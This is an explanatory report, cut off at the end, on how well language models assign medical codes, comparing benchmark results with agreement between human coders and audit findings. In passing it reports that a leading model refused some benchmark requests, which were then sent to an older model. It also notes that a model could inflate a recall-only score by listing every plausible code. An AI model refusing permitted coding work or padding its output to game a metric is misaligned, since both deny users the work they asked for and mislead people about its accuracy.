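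Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, asked GPT-4 for the identifiers of 18,800 HPO terms. The average term appeared about 22,000 times in PubMed Central, but the average identifier appeared only once. Accuracy was moderately correlated with how often the identifier appeared (0.33) and almost uncorrelated with how often the term did (0.03). GPT-4 was right for 57% of the 462 terms whose identifiers were common enough for the researchers' statistical model to predict success, and for 7% of the rest. The later study by Hier and colleagues found that the models recalled only 0.3% of identifiers for the 40% of HPO terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease. A term's depth in the hierarchy made little difference once the researchers accounted for exposure.

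The same holds for diagnosis codes. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for 11,494 of the shorter ICD-10 codes and used Google to count the web pages that contained both a code and its description. The codes were then sorted into 50 groups by this count. GPT-4 was almost always more accurate on groups with higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This figure is not comparable with the 0.33 for HPO, because averaging over groups removes most of the scatter between individual codes.

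So the codes at risk are the ones that people seldom write next to their descriptions, which aren't necessarily the codes for rare diseases. These studies show this for wrong answers in general. It is less clear whether it also holds for nonexistent codes, because Born and colleagues did not count how often SNOMED CT identifiers appear in text.

### Codes from older editions

Training text accumulates over years and seldom states which edition a code comes from. Plantar fascial fibromatosis was coded as M72.2 until October 2026. A model trained on text from before then will prefer M72.2 to the codes that replaced it, because M72.2 appeared more often in its training.

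Outdated codes account for only a small part of the problem in SNOMED CT, since nearly all the nonexistent identifiers that Born and colleagues found had a wrong check digit and so had never been official. Outdated codes are also not unique to language models. The share of retired identifiers was 4% to 5% for the language models and 3.5% for Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial tool that does not generate identifiers freely. When Born and colleagues gave the language models candidates from the current edition, the share of retired identifiers fell below 1%.

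### Prompts that demand a code

Many of these experiments gave the model no acceptable way to decline. Bombieri and colleagues told it to "write only the corresponding ICD-10 ID", and Hier and colleagues asked it to return only the code. A model that replied "I don't know" would have disobeyed the instruction, so some of the errors in these studies are forced guesses.

Allowing a model to decline doesn't necessarily help, though. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

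Born and colleagues' end-to-end prompt for medical codes let the model write zeros if it was uncertain, yet the share of nonexistent identifiers was nearly the same as when the prompt required an identifier for every listed phrase. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed in other ways too, and the end-to-end share may count the zeros as nonexistent identifiers.

The retrieval experiment suggests that the zeros made little difference. Its prompt also allowed zeros when none of the five candidates fit, yet the two Claude models produced only one nonexistent identifier each and GPT-5.2 produced none. The researchers may not have counted zeros as nonexistent, in which case the end-to-end figures consist entirely of invented identifiers, even though the models were allowed to decline. Or they may have counted them, in which case the models almost never declined in the retrieval experiment,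 even when the candidates were poor.

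## How well do current models code a whole patient record?

In most of the tests described so far, the model received the name of a condition and had to supply its code. With a whole patient record, it must first work out which conditions need a code, and a hospital stay often needs a dozen or more codes. In a comparison of 107 models on real hospital stays, the best one matched just under two thirds of the codes professional coders had assigned, and most of the errors were omissions.

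### The MedCode benchmark

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, built its *MedCode* benchmark (2026) from 2,755 de-identified hospital stays. The record of each stay includes a discharge summary and the notes that doctors and consulting specialists wrote during it. Two certified coders independently assigned primary and secondary diagnosis codes to each stay, then settled their differences together. They could use a professional lookup tool but no AI model. The models receive the same records and must list the ICD-10-CM codes. Vals AI mentions no lookup tool for the models, so they presumably code from memory.

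These are some of the scores as of October 29, 2026:

| Rank | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63.57% |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59.06% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 58.80% |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 | 56.07% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 55.92% |
| 13 | GPT-5.1 | 52.73% |
| 19 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.80% |
| 29 | GPT-6 Astra | 48.49% |
| 107 | Command A+ | 19.72% |

The top score has risen by almost eight points since February, when Gemini 3 Flash led with 55.92% (Krishnan, 2026, *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works*). But newer models are often no better than older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored below GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost 14 points below Claude Opus 5, although it used more than twice as many tokens per record and took ten times as long.

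Small differences in the table mean little. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Nonthinking)* reports a score of 48.24%, plus or minus about two points, and the margins for other models are similar. Second and third place are therefore tied, while the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 is far too large to be chance. The same page lists 109 models and ranks Claude Opus 4.6 30th, as in October, so the two models added since then apparently scored lower.

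When the leader, Claude Opus 5, refused a request, Vals AI (2026) sent it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the leader's answers could in principle have come from the older model. However, Vals AI does not list MedCode among the tests whose scores were affected.

### What the score counts

Vals AI does not publish a formula for its accuracy figure. Its charts sort the codes on the coders' list into correct, mismatched and missing, so the figure seems to be recall, the share of required codes that the model found. "Mismatched" probably refers to a correct code under the wrong heading, such as a secondary diagnosis that the model gave as the primary one.

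None of the three categories covers extra codes. If accuracy means recall, a model that outputs I12.9, N18.4 and I10 for the first section's patient with hypertensive kidney disease scores 100%, despite the unsupported I10. A model could then raise its score by listing every code that might apply. The published results also don't show how many of a model's codes don't exist.

This could be one reason why some newer models score lower. A model that lists only the codes it can justify will lose recall, even if its codes are more often right. Vals AI doesn't explain the lower scores, and this explanation can't be checked without a count of extra codes.

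A token limit is another possible cause. According to its description of MedCode, Vals AI allows each model 30,000 tokens, but Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a maximum of 128,000 for that model. If the lower limit applied, a model that reasoned at length could run out of tokens before finishing its list of codes.

### Which codes models miss

Nearly all models do better on primary diagnoses than on secondary ones. They also do well on codes for common physical illnesses, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes, I10 for hypertension and N17.9 for acute kidney failure. Their scores drop sharply in ICD-10-CM chapters F, for mental and behavioral disorders, and Z, for circumstances that affect a patient's health or care but aren't illnesses. Vals AI left out chapter O, which covers pregnancy and childbirth, because removing identifying details had made those codes unreliable to score.

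Krishnan attributes the weak results in mental health to coding conventions that demand more clinical judgment, but that explanation doesn't fit F32.A, unspecified depression, which models often get wrong. Coders assign F32.A when the doctor has written only "depression", which requires very little judgment. Until October 2021 they used F32.9 for the same wording, and a model that learned from older text may still do so.

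Another explanation is that F and Z codes often describe a patient's background. Someone admitted with pneumonia may also have depression, take insulin and have smoked for years, and each of these can need a code even if the record mentions it only in a list. These are secondary diagnoses, which models are generally worse at coding.

Other Z codes are easy to miss because they record the reason for a visit rather than an illness. When a patient is admitted for chemotherapy, the guidelines require a Z code for the chemotherapy visit, listed before the code for the cancer. A model that codes only the cancer has identified the illness correctly but left out the primary diagnosis. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) uses chemotherapy admissions as an example of how coding goes wrong.

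Vals AI also scored the models on categories alone, so F32.9 would count as a match for F32.A. The best models still did poorly. Vals AI concludes that the models fail mainly by missing the diagnosis completely, rather than by choosing the wrong level of detail.

That conclusion may go too far, because a model can identify a condition and still choose the wrong category. If it gives I10 for the patient with hypertensive kidney disease, it has identified the hypertension but misapplied the rule linking it to kidney disease. The correct category, I12, would still count as missing.

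Models struggle with long records even when they don't have to assign codes. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports results on a benchmark in which models must combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as insurance reviewers do. The best pass rate is 43.9%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and the best completeness score is 64.8%.

### Right condition, wrong detail

Earlier studies put more emphasis on wrong codes that were close to the right one. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) found that these near misses in the ICD hierarchy made up a substantial share of the tested models' failures.

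According to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), a vendor's summary, a hand surgery study tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini on 90 charts from three surgeons, covering carpal tunnel, cubital tunnel and trigger finger release. The models chose the right CPT code 91.5% of the time and the right ICD-10 code 23.9% of the time. The *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* published the study in August 2026, but its scores describe an earlier generation of models.

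The most common ICD-10 error was in laterality: the model left out the side of the body or got it wrong. Carpal tunnel syndrome is G56.01 on the right, G56.02 on the left, G56.03 on both sides and G56.00 for an unspecified side. A model that writes G56.00 when the note says "right" has identified the condition and chosen a real code, but the guidelines reserve that code for records that leave the side unclear.

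The CPT codes were much easier because three operations need only a few codes and CPT records the side of the body in a separate modifier. The 91.5% is therefore weak evidence about how well models code surgery in general.

In this study, adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning made no meaningful difference, but stressing laterality did help. HCC Buddy gives a figure of 40% but doesn't make clear whether that is the new accuracy or the size of the improvement.

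Other narrow tests have produced high scores. The University of California, San Francisco tested its own language model on 124 consecutive operations on the inner ear and nearby nerves. The model coded 86.3% of them correctly by the surgeons' standard, compared with 49.2% for the hospital's human coders. This test also covered a single kind of surgery, and the model didn't have to find a long list of background conditions.

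### Training models on coded records

The models on the MedCode leaderboard are general-purpose systems. Wang and colleagues asked how much a language model improves if developers train it specifically for coding. They used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and hospital records from the MIMIC databases. They compared four approaches:

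- **Prompting.** The model gets a discharge summary and instructions, in some versions with three similar coded cases or a request to reason first.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on discharge summaries paired with the codes that the hospital assigned, and learns to reproduce those codes.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model writes eight answers for each summary. A program computes the F1 of each answer, and training makes the better answers more likely.
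- **Reinforcement learning with hints.** The researchers record which codes the model still misses on each training summary. In about half of the later training prompts, they reveal one to five of those codes, favoring rare and often-missed ones. The model gets no hints in the final test.

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others for the same summary. It subtracts the group's average F1 from the answer's F1 and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there were only four answers, with F1 scores of 20%, 40%, 40% and 60%. The average is 40% and the standard deviation about 14 points, so the answers get −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. An answer for a difficult summary can get a positive score even with a low F1, as long as it is above the group's average.

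The table gives F1 scores for the larger model on records coded in ICD-10, next to those of the classifier PLM-ICD.

| Method | 50 commonest codes, micro | Full list, micro | Full list, macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompting result | 11.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 58.6% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 73.4% | 58.7% | 21.2% |
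| PLM-ICD (classifier) | 73.5% | 59.6% | 23.7% |

Training narrows the language model's gap to the classifier in micro F1 from more than 56 points to about one. In macro F1, which counts rare codes as much as common ones, the trained model is still 2.5 points behind. On older records coded in ICD-9-CM, the best trained model trails by about three points in micro F1 and eight in macro F1. Wang and colleagues point out that a classifier scores every code on its list for every record, while a language model has to recall a rare code before it can write it.

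Most of the improvement comes from supervised fine-tuning, and part of that gain is better formatting. The prompted models often wrote invalid codes or put their codes outside the marked part of the answer, where the scoring program ignored them. The 3.0% is also a result for very small models. It can't be compared directly with MedCode scores, but general-purpose models that score around 50% or 60% on MedCode without any training by the testers are clearly much better coders than these two were before training.

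Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a model as large as those at the top of the MedCode leaderboard. Wang and colleagues used only small models to limit the computing required. Even for these, reinforcement learning on the full list took about 160 hours on four high-end chips.

### Fifty codes and the full list

Four of the five methods in the table score within a point of each other on the 50 most common codes. On the full list, the scores differ more and are all much lower. Researchers have often reported results on the 50 most common codes because that test is easier to run, but it leaves out the less common codes, which are the hardest to assign.

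Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) report the clearest figures in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work down the ICD-10-CM hierarchy, choosing first among chapters, then among the branches below them, until it reached complete codes. They tested the method on 1,000 discharge summaries, once with the 50 most common codes and once with all 15,761 codes in their data.

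| | 50 codes | 15,761 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Average required codes per record | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Micro F1 | 70.9% | 52.7% |
| Macro F1 | 65.1% | 25.6% |

The 50-code test leaves out about 60% of the codes that a record requires. The codes it keeps have the most training examples and few close neighbors on the list that a model could confuse them with. With the longer list, the model found about 80% of the right chapters, but its recall for complete codes was 49%, compared with 70% on the short list.

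Even the longer list covers only about a fifth of ICD-10-CM, which had 74,719 active codes in April 2026. Wang and colleagues' "full" list is also incomplete, because they left out codes with fewer than ten training examples. Neither result shows how a model handles a diagnosis that its training hospital never coded. Both studies also used data from a single medical center in Boston.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Singh and colleagues found no benefit from reinforcement learning. But they tried it only on the 50 most common codes, where Wang and colleagues also gained less than a point. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 5,000 coded summaries helped far more, raising the micro F1 on the longer list from 47.8% to 52.7%.

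They also report that their method easily beat PLM-ICD, which scored a micro F1 of 19.6% on the longer list. That comparison depends on the small training set, since PLM-ICD reached 59.6% with much more data in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### More omissions than additions

MedCode doesn't count extra codes, so it can't show whether models leave out more codes than they wrongly add. Studies that report both precision and recall can. If a record set requires 100 codes and a system has a recall of 37% and a precision of 59%, it finds 37 codes and misses 63. Those 37 are 59% of what it wrote, so it wrote about 63 codes, of which 26 were extra. The same calculation for four systems, all on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, gives:

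| System | Found | Missed | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the code books (Soni and colleagues) | 37 | 63 | 26 |
| Hierarchy method, 15,761 codes (Singh and colleagues) | 49 | 51 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints, full list (Wang and colleagues) | 55 | 45 | 32 |
| PLM-ICD, full list (Wang and colleagues) | 57 | 43 | 34 |

All four models missed more codes than they wrongly added. The difference was largest for GPT-5, which Soni and colleagues told to leave out any code with unclear support. GPT-5 produced exactly the right set of codes for at most 1% of the stays.

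Some of the omissions are due to missing information. The hospital's coders had the whole chart, while the systems in the table received only the discharge summary. Singh and colleagues describe a patient whose reference codes include E78.5 (high blood lipids), although the summary never mentions a lipid disorder. A model given only that summary was right to omit the code. The reference codes are also incomplete, so some of the "extra" codes the models assigned may be correct.

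Almost none of the errors in this table are invented codes, although public discussion of AI and medical codes has concentrated on them. The last three rows can't contain any, because a classifier and the hierarchy method can only choose listed codes, and Wang and colleagues' program discards invalid ones. The systems still missed between 43 and 51 of every 100 required codes.

Removing an invented code does not supply the correct one. If a model outputs I12.7 and N18.4 for the patient with kidney disease, a lookup can delete I12.7, but I12.9 is still missing. The deletion at least alerts a human coder to a problem. If the model had output only N18.4, the lookup would have had nothing to reject, and I12.9 would have no confidence score because the model never output it.

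## How often do human coders agree, and what do audits find?

Two professional coders working independently on the same hospital record often agree on only a third to two thirds of the codes they assign between them. Audit results are more reassuring. A federal review of a random sample of claims estimated that 6.55% of traditional Medicare spending was improper, and wrong codes were only one of the causes.

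An agreement study measures how often a second coder, working independently, assigns the same codes as the first. An audit checks whether the record supports a code that has already been submitted, so two coders can choose different codes and both pass.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of decisions on which two coders gave the same answer. It can be misleading for rare codes. Suppose two coders each read 100 records and decide whether I12.9, the code for hypertensive kidney disease, applies. Each assigns it to five records, but they have only one of those records in common. Their percent agreement is still 92%, because neither assigned the code to 91 of the records.

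| | Coder B assigns I12.9 | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A assigns I12.9** | 1 | 4 |
| **Coder A does not** | 4 | 91 |

The coders agree on 92 of the 100 records, only slightly more than the 90.5% expected by chance. If each had picked five records at random to receive the code, both would have assigned it to 0.25% of the records on average (5% × 5%), and both would have left it out of 90.25% (95% × 95%).

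Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In this example it is also 0.16. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can be used with more than two coders and when some coders have skipped records.

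Jaccard overlap is the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. It ignores the 91 records where neither used the code, so here it is 1/9, or 11%. Ignoring codes that neither coder used makes it well suited to whole records. A hospital stay needs perhaps a dozen of some 70,000 codes, so two coders who have no codes in common still agree on more than 99.9% of the yes-or-no decisions.

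Jaccard overlap (J) can also be converted to F1, the usual score for models. If one coder's list is treated as the answer key for the other's, F1 = 2J / (1 + J), regardless of which coder's list is the key. An overlap of 50% therefore corresponds to an F1 of 67%. The conversion is exact when J is calculated from counts pooled across records, and approximate when J is averaged over records.

### How MDACE's agreement rose to 0.97

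The coders of MDACE, the set of professionally coded hospital records, reached an alpha of 0.97 only after discussing their differences. Later papers cite this figure as high agreement.

In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had two coders independently code the same three inpatient charts and mark the passage that supported each code. Their alpha was 0.53. The coders then reviewed each other's work wherever they disagreed, and their supervisor decided any cases they couldn't settle. Alpha after this process was 0.97, which reflects how few differences remained rather than how often two coders agree on their own.

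*Code Like Humans* (2025), a paper on a language-model coding system, correctly describes the 0.97 as agreement after adjudication. Gan and colleagues wrongly present it as agreement across 384 inpatient encounters. The dataset has only 302 inpatient charts, and 384 is the number of annotations (codes attached to passages).

The initial alpha of 0.53 is also hard to interpret, because it counts some matching codes as disagreements. In one chart, both coders assigned I46.9, the code for cardiac arrest, but one had marked "asystole" in the discharge summary and the other "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note. This counted as a disagreement, although the patient's list of codes would have been the same.

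Coders also differed on whether to assign codes for symptoms and for the external causes of injuries, because these codes are not essential for billing. Agreement between a second pair of coders, who coded for physicians' fees, rose from 0.24 to 0.96. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the low initial agreement to one coder's inexperience. That coder assigned a traumatic nerve palsy H49.20, the general code for a palsy of that nerve, instead of S04.40XA, the code for an injury to it.

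### Recoding the same hospital stays

The MDACE charts come from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care patients, so they already had codes from the hospital's own staff. The hospital had recorded 5,250 codes for the 302 stays, and the MDACE coders recorded 3,414. The two lists had 2,370 codes in common, which is a Jaccard overlap of 38%, or an F1 of 55%.

Cheng and colleagues gave the MDACE coders access to the hospital's codes and let them search a chart again for any they had not used. The coders still confirmed only 45% of the hospital's codes.

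Missing documents explain some of this gap. More than 37% of the stays lacked operative notes, so the coders could not confirm many procedures. Procedure codes made up a third of the codes they failed to confirm, and leaving those out would raise the F1 to about 61%. The MDACE coders also worked under newer guidelines and in ICD-10, and software translated their codes into ICD-9 for the comparison. Cheng and colleagues note that nobody can separate these causes without knowing how the hospital's coders worked.

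Gan and colleagues then had another certified coder recode 61 of the stays under the April 2025 guidelines, producing a dataset called MDACE-2025. Agreement between the new codes and the original MDACE codes, measured by alpha, was 0.67 for diagnoses, 0.41 for procedures and 0.66 overall. The average number of codes per stay rose from 11.1 to 14.8, largely because the new coder added Z codes for things like allergies and medical history.

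Gan and colleagues attribute the low figure for procedures mainly to a rule in the 2025 guidelines that an operative note must support a procedure code. But Cheng and colleagues described the same requirement in 2023, so some of the difference may come from how strictly each coder applied it. Because the experiment used one new coder and new guidelines, it can't separate their effects.

Gan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Fung and colleagues (2019) and Nesterov and colleagues (2025), in which pairs of coders had a Jaccard overlap of 31% to 53%. The table puts these results on the same scale as model scores.

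| Comparison | Jaccard overlap | Equivalent F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MDACE inpatient coders before discussion | 65% | 79% |
| Pairs of coders in the two earlier studies | 31% to 53% | 47% to 69% |
| MDACE coders and the hospital's coders | 38% | 55% |

The first row uses Hooper's measure, which is the same as Jaccard overlap. It covers only three charts and probably understates agreement on codes, for the reason given above. The scores in the lower rows are in the same range as the better models' scores on hospital records. However, the human and model scores come from different records and different reference codes, so the similarity doesn't mean the models are as good as human coders.

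### A weak human baseline

In *Read, Attend, and Code*, Kim and Ganapathi (2021) hired two certified coders with more than five years of hospital experience to code 508 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, then scored the coders and their own classifier against the hospital's codes. The classifier's codes had a Jaccard overlap of 42.0% with the hospital's, 3.9 times the coders' overlap, which puts the coders at about 11%.

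The hired coders did badly mainly because they wrote few codes. The hospital's lists averaged roughly 16 codes per stay. The coders' recall was 12.1%, which together with the overlap implies a precision of around 50%. They therefore wrote about four codes per stay, of which about two matched the hospital's.

The coders may have been working too fast. They finished in about 30 hours over a week. If each worked all 30 hours, they coded more than eight summaries an hour. Kim and Ganapathi give 2.5 charts an hour as typical for an inpatient coder, though a full chart takes longer to read than a summary. The coders also had to find each code in a list of 4,075 on a web page and click on it.

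The hospital coders' access to the full chart explains little of the gap. In MDACE, 87% of the passages supporting inpatient codes were in discharge summaries, so a coder who read only the summary should have been able to find far more than one code in eight.

Kim and Ganapathi describe their classifier as passing the human baseline, but write that they are not claiming superhuman accuracy. They did not compare the two hired coders with each other. They say a better test would have had two people code every summary and a third resolve the differences, but they ran out of time. The 11% is therefore a poor estimate of how often careful coders agree.

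### Intensive care

Doctors who code their own patients' records also disagree a great deal. *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (Misset, Nakache and colleagues, 2008) examined 100 patient records from French intensive care units. The treating physician had already coded each record. Two senior physicians from other units, trained in the same coding guidelines, then coded it again without seeing the first codes.

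All three physicians agreed on only 18% of the codes. Two agreed on another 30%, and only one physician chose each of the remaining 52%. The overall kappa was 0.26. The physicians averaged similar numbers of codes per patient (4.1, 5.5 and 4.3), so they mostly differed over which codes to include.

Physicians also often disagreed on the principal diagnosis, which helps determine how much a French hospital is paid for the stay. Both outside physicians agreed with the treating physician's choice for 34% of patients, and neither agreed for 31%.

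These were physicians rather than professional coders, and the outside physicians had only a two- or three-page summary of each patient. The treating physician may have known things the summary left out, but that can't explain why the two outside physicians, who read the same summary, disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.82 for unspecified coma but only 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most common diagnosis in the sample.

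### From category to full code

Agreement on a full code requires agreement on its category, so percent agreement can only stay the same or fall as codes get longer. *The use of diagnostic coding in chiropractic practice* measured the drop on a single set of diagnoses. Its code set, ICPC-2, is a short classification for primary care, with a companion list of more specific terms. In *The use of diagnostic coding in chiropractic practice*, 14 chiropractors supplied 167 codes:

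| Level | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-character category | 52% | 17% | 0.4 |
| Specific term | 35% | 6% | 0.3 |

Percent agreement fell by a third, from 52% for the category to 35% for the term. Kappa fell less because the agreement expected by chance also fell, from 17% to 6%, as coders had more options to choose from. Kappa is (52 − 17) / (100 − 17), or 0.42, for the category and (35 − 6) / (100 − 6), or 0.31, for the term.

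Misset and colleagues also found higher agreement on a category than on full codes. For the category A41, which covers septicemia, the kappas between pairs of physicians were 0.69 to 0.77. For the four most common full codes, the kappas between the treating physician and each outside physician were 0.25 to 0.52. These are different diagnoses, though, and septicemia may be easier to agree on than respiratory failure.

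Physicians can also disagree about individual patients even when kappa is high. Fifteen patients received a septicemia code from at least one of the three physicians, but only six received it from all three. A researcher selecting septicemia patients would get a different group depending on which physician's codes they used.

Misset and colleagues shortened every code to four characters before comparing them. ICD-10-CM codes can have seven, so coders in the United States can also disagree on characters that these kappas don't cover.

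### Codes for office and emergency visits

Doctors bill for most visits with CPT's evaluation and management codes, which grade a visit by how much work it involved. An office visit by an established patient might be coded 99213, or 99214 if it was more complex. Experts disagree about which level to assign even though there are only a few.

King, Lipsky and Sharp (2000), in *Current Procedural Terminology Coding*, sent six invented visit notes to five coding specialists, who all had at least 12 years of experience and had taught coding. The specialists agreed unanimously on one note, split four to one on four notes, and split three to two on the last. On average, two specialists agreed 63% of the time. Their codes for the same note were never more than one level apart.

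The experts' reasons varied more than the codes they chose. All five agreed on the code for only one note, 99202, but their ratings amounted to four different explanations for it. They graded the patient history at three different levels and disagreed on whether the medical decision was straightforward or moderately complex. King and colleagues suggest that experts may judge the level of a visit by their overall impression instead of adding up the elements as the rules require.

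For *Accuracy of CPT evaluation and management coding by family physicians*, King, Sharp and Lipsky (2001) mailed six hypothetical notes to 600 randomly selected family physicians in Illinois and compared the replies with the codes of five experts. The physicians matched the experts on 52% of notes for established patients and 17% of notes for new patients. They tended to choose too low a level for established patients and too high a level for new ones.

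Later work found that professionals also have this difficulty. In a survey reported by PsychiatryOnline, certified coding specialists agreed on the right code for hypothetical visits only slightly more than half the time. *CPT-4 coding inconsistent; templates could help* describes a study by Bentley, Wilson and colleagues (2002) of agencies that coded emergency charts for one Michigan hospital system. Agreement between the agencies was poor to fair. They also differed in how often they used each level, so a hospital's bills could change when it switched agencies, even if its patients stayed the same.

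All of these studies are over twenty years old, and the AMA has since simplified the rules. In 2021, the history and examination stopped determining the level of an office visit.

A more recent Canadian study found somewhat better agreement on an easier task. Park, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment*, compared physicians' codes for 150 emergency visits at a children's hospital with those of an expert billing auditor. The auditor did not see the physicians' codes, so this was an agreement study rather than an audit. The physicians and the auditor agreed on 68.7% of visits. In 27 of the 47 disagreements, the physician had chosen the lower code.

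The code set was British Columbia's billing scale, which has only three levels. Two people choosing among three levels at random would agree a third of the time, so 68.7% is less impressive than it would be for ICD-10-CM. Park and colleagues also report 0.72 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive than kappa to how common each answer is. They used a version that gives partial credit for near misses, so the 0.72 isn't directly comparable with the kappas above.

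The quality of the notes seems to affect agreement. The auditor flagged seven of the 150 records for poor documentation and would have agreed with the physician on two of them if the notes had been complete. Agreement was 75.9% when a trainee took part in the visit and 59.7% when none did. Trainees may write fuller notes, but they may also see simpler patients.

### What audits measure

The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) program is the broadest audit of US medical claims. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* explains that each year reviewers check a stratified random sample of traditional Medicare claims against the rules on coverage, coding and payment. Because the sample is random, the results apply to traditional Medicare as a whole.

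CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) gives an improper payment rate of 6.55% for claims submitted between July 2023 and June 2024. The previous report's rate was 7.66%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*.

The 6.55% improper payment rate measures money, not the share of medical codes that are incorrect. An incorrect diagnosis code that leaves the payment unchanged doesn't add to the rate. The rate also includes many problems unrelated to choosing a code. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, defines improper payments to include underpayments and payments for which there is too little information to judge, and notes that not all improper payments are fraud or abuse.

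"Incorrect coding" is only one of CMS's error categories, so it accounts for less than 6.55% of spending. But the categories overlap in practice. In skilled nursing facilities, where the improper payment rate was 11.8%, the most common problem was that reviewers changed the billing level after reading the records. CMS classifies this as "insufficient documentation", although it changes the code on the bill. Other common problems were purely administrative, such as a missing order or an inadequate physician's certification.

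The closest audit figure to a rate of unsupported diagnosis codes comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the coverage. Medicare pays these insurers more for sicker members, judging sickness partly by diagnosis codes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 6.09% of payments were improper in 2025, up from 5.61% in 2024. The main cause was that insurers did not provide enough documentation to support their members' diagnoses. The rate is a share of payments rather than codes, and a missing document doesn't prove that the patient lacked the disease.

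Audits aimed at a particular kind of claim can find far higher error rates. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Podiatrists’ Claims for Evaluation and Management Services* (2025) examined visits that podiatrists had billed to Medicare. Of 100 sampled claims, 44 did not comply with the rules because they had the wrong code, had too little documentation, or billed for a visit that was not separate from another service. The 44% isn't comparable to CERT's 6.55%, because it counts claims instead of money and covers only one type of service. Applying it to all doctors, or to human coders in general, would greatly exaggerate how often they make errors.

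Even an audit of a random sample will probably find fewer errors than an agreement study finds differences, because an auditor who would have chosen 99214 may still accept 99213 as defensible. Misset and colleagues cite an estimate that outside coders would change 32% to 42% of the diagnoses in European and US hospitals. That is several times the share of Medicare money that auditors call improper.

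### Why people seldom submit nonexistent codes

Nearly all the errors in these studies are real codes assigned incorrectly or codes that a coder left out. For example, the inexperienced MDACE coder's H49.20 is a real code, as are 99213 and 99214. Human coders look codes up, often in software that offers only current ones. Billing systems also reject most nonexistent codes, so audits of paid claims provide almost no evidence of how often people write them. Kim and Ganapathi's coders could not have written a nonexistent code because they had to pick from a list.

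The main exception is an expired code, such as the 28293 that the surgeons appear to have used in the test on orthopedic notes.

A fair comparison of human coders and models would apply the same lookups and billing checks to both before counting unsupported and missing codes. Human coders' work has usually been through such a check already. If a human coder and a model each get 30% of their codes wrong, a lookup might still remove some of the model's errors.

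### How noisy reference codes limit scores

A model's score depends on the quality of the answer key. Suppose a record requires ten codes, but the hospital's coder found only eight of them and added two that the record doesn't support. A perfect model would list the ten correct codes and match eight of the ten in the key, so its precision, recall and F1 would all be 80%.

Suppose a second human coder is as good as the first, also finding eight of the ten correct codes and adding two wrong ones, but makes mistakes independently. Two coders rarely add the same wrong code, so the second coder will match about 6.4 codes on the key on average (80% of the eight correct ones). The second coder's F1 is therefore about 64%, even though 80% of that coder's codes are right. In practice, coders tend to miss the same difficult codes, which raises their agreement without making either more accurate.

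A model can also score higher than the perfect model's 80%. If it has trained on the same hospital's records, it can learn the coders' habits, including their usual omissions, and get credit for repeating them. Its score would then measure how well it reproduces that hospital's coding, and could fall if the model is used at another hospital.

MDACE-2025 shows how much a classifier's score depends on the reference codes. On the same 61 stays, the classifier PLM-ICD had an F1 of 53% against the old codes and 48% against the new ones. Some of its codes that had counted as extra became correct, but the new coder's lists were longer, so there were more codes it could miss.

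The same problem affects the many experiments that use MIMIC's original codes as the answer key. *Code Like Humans* notes doubts about whether those codes should serve as a gold standard. If MDACE's coders were right to leave out even half of the codes they could not confirm, a model that correctly omitted those codes would lose recall in every such experiment.

Noise in the reference codes makes small differences between models hard to interpret, but it doesn't account for every low score. A model that assigns I10 to a patient with hypertension and chronic kidney disease breaks an explicit coding rule, even if two human coders would disagree about the rest of the record.

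### What a fair comparison needs

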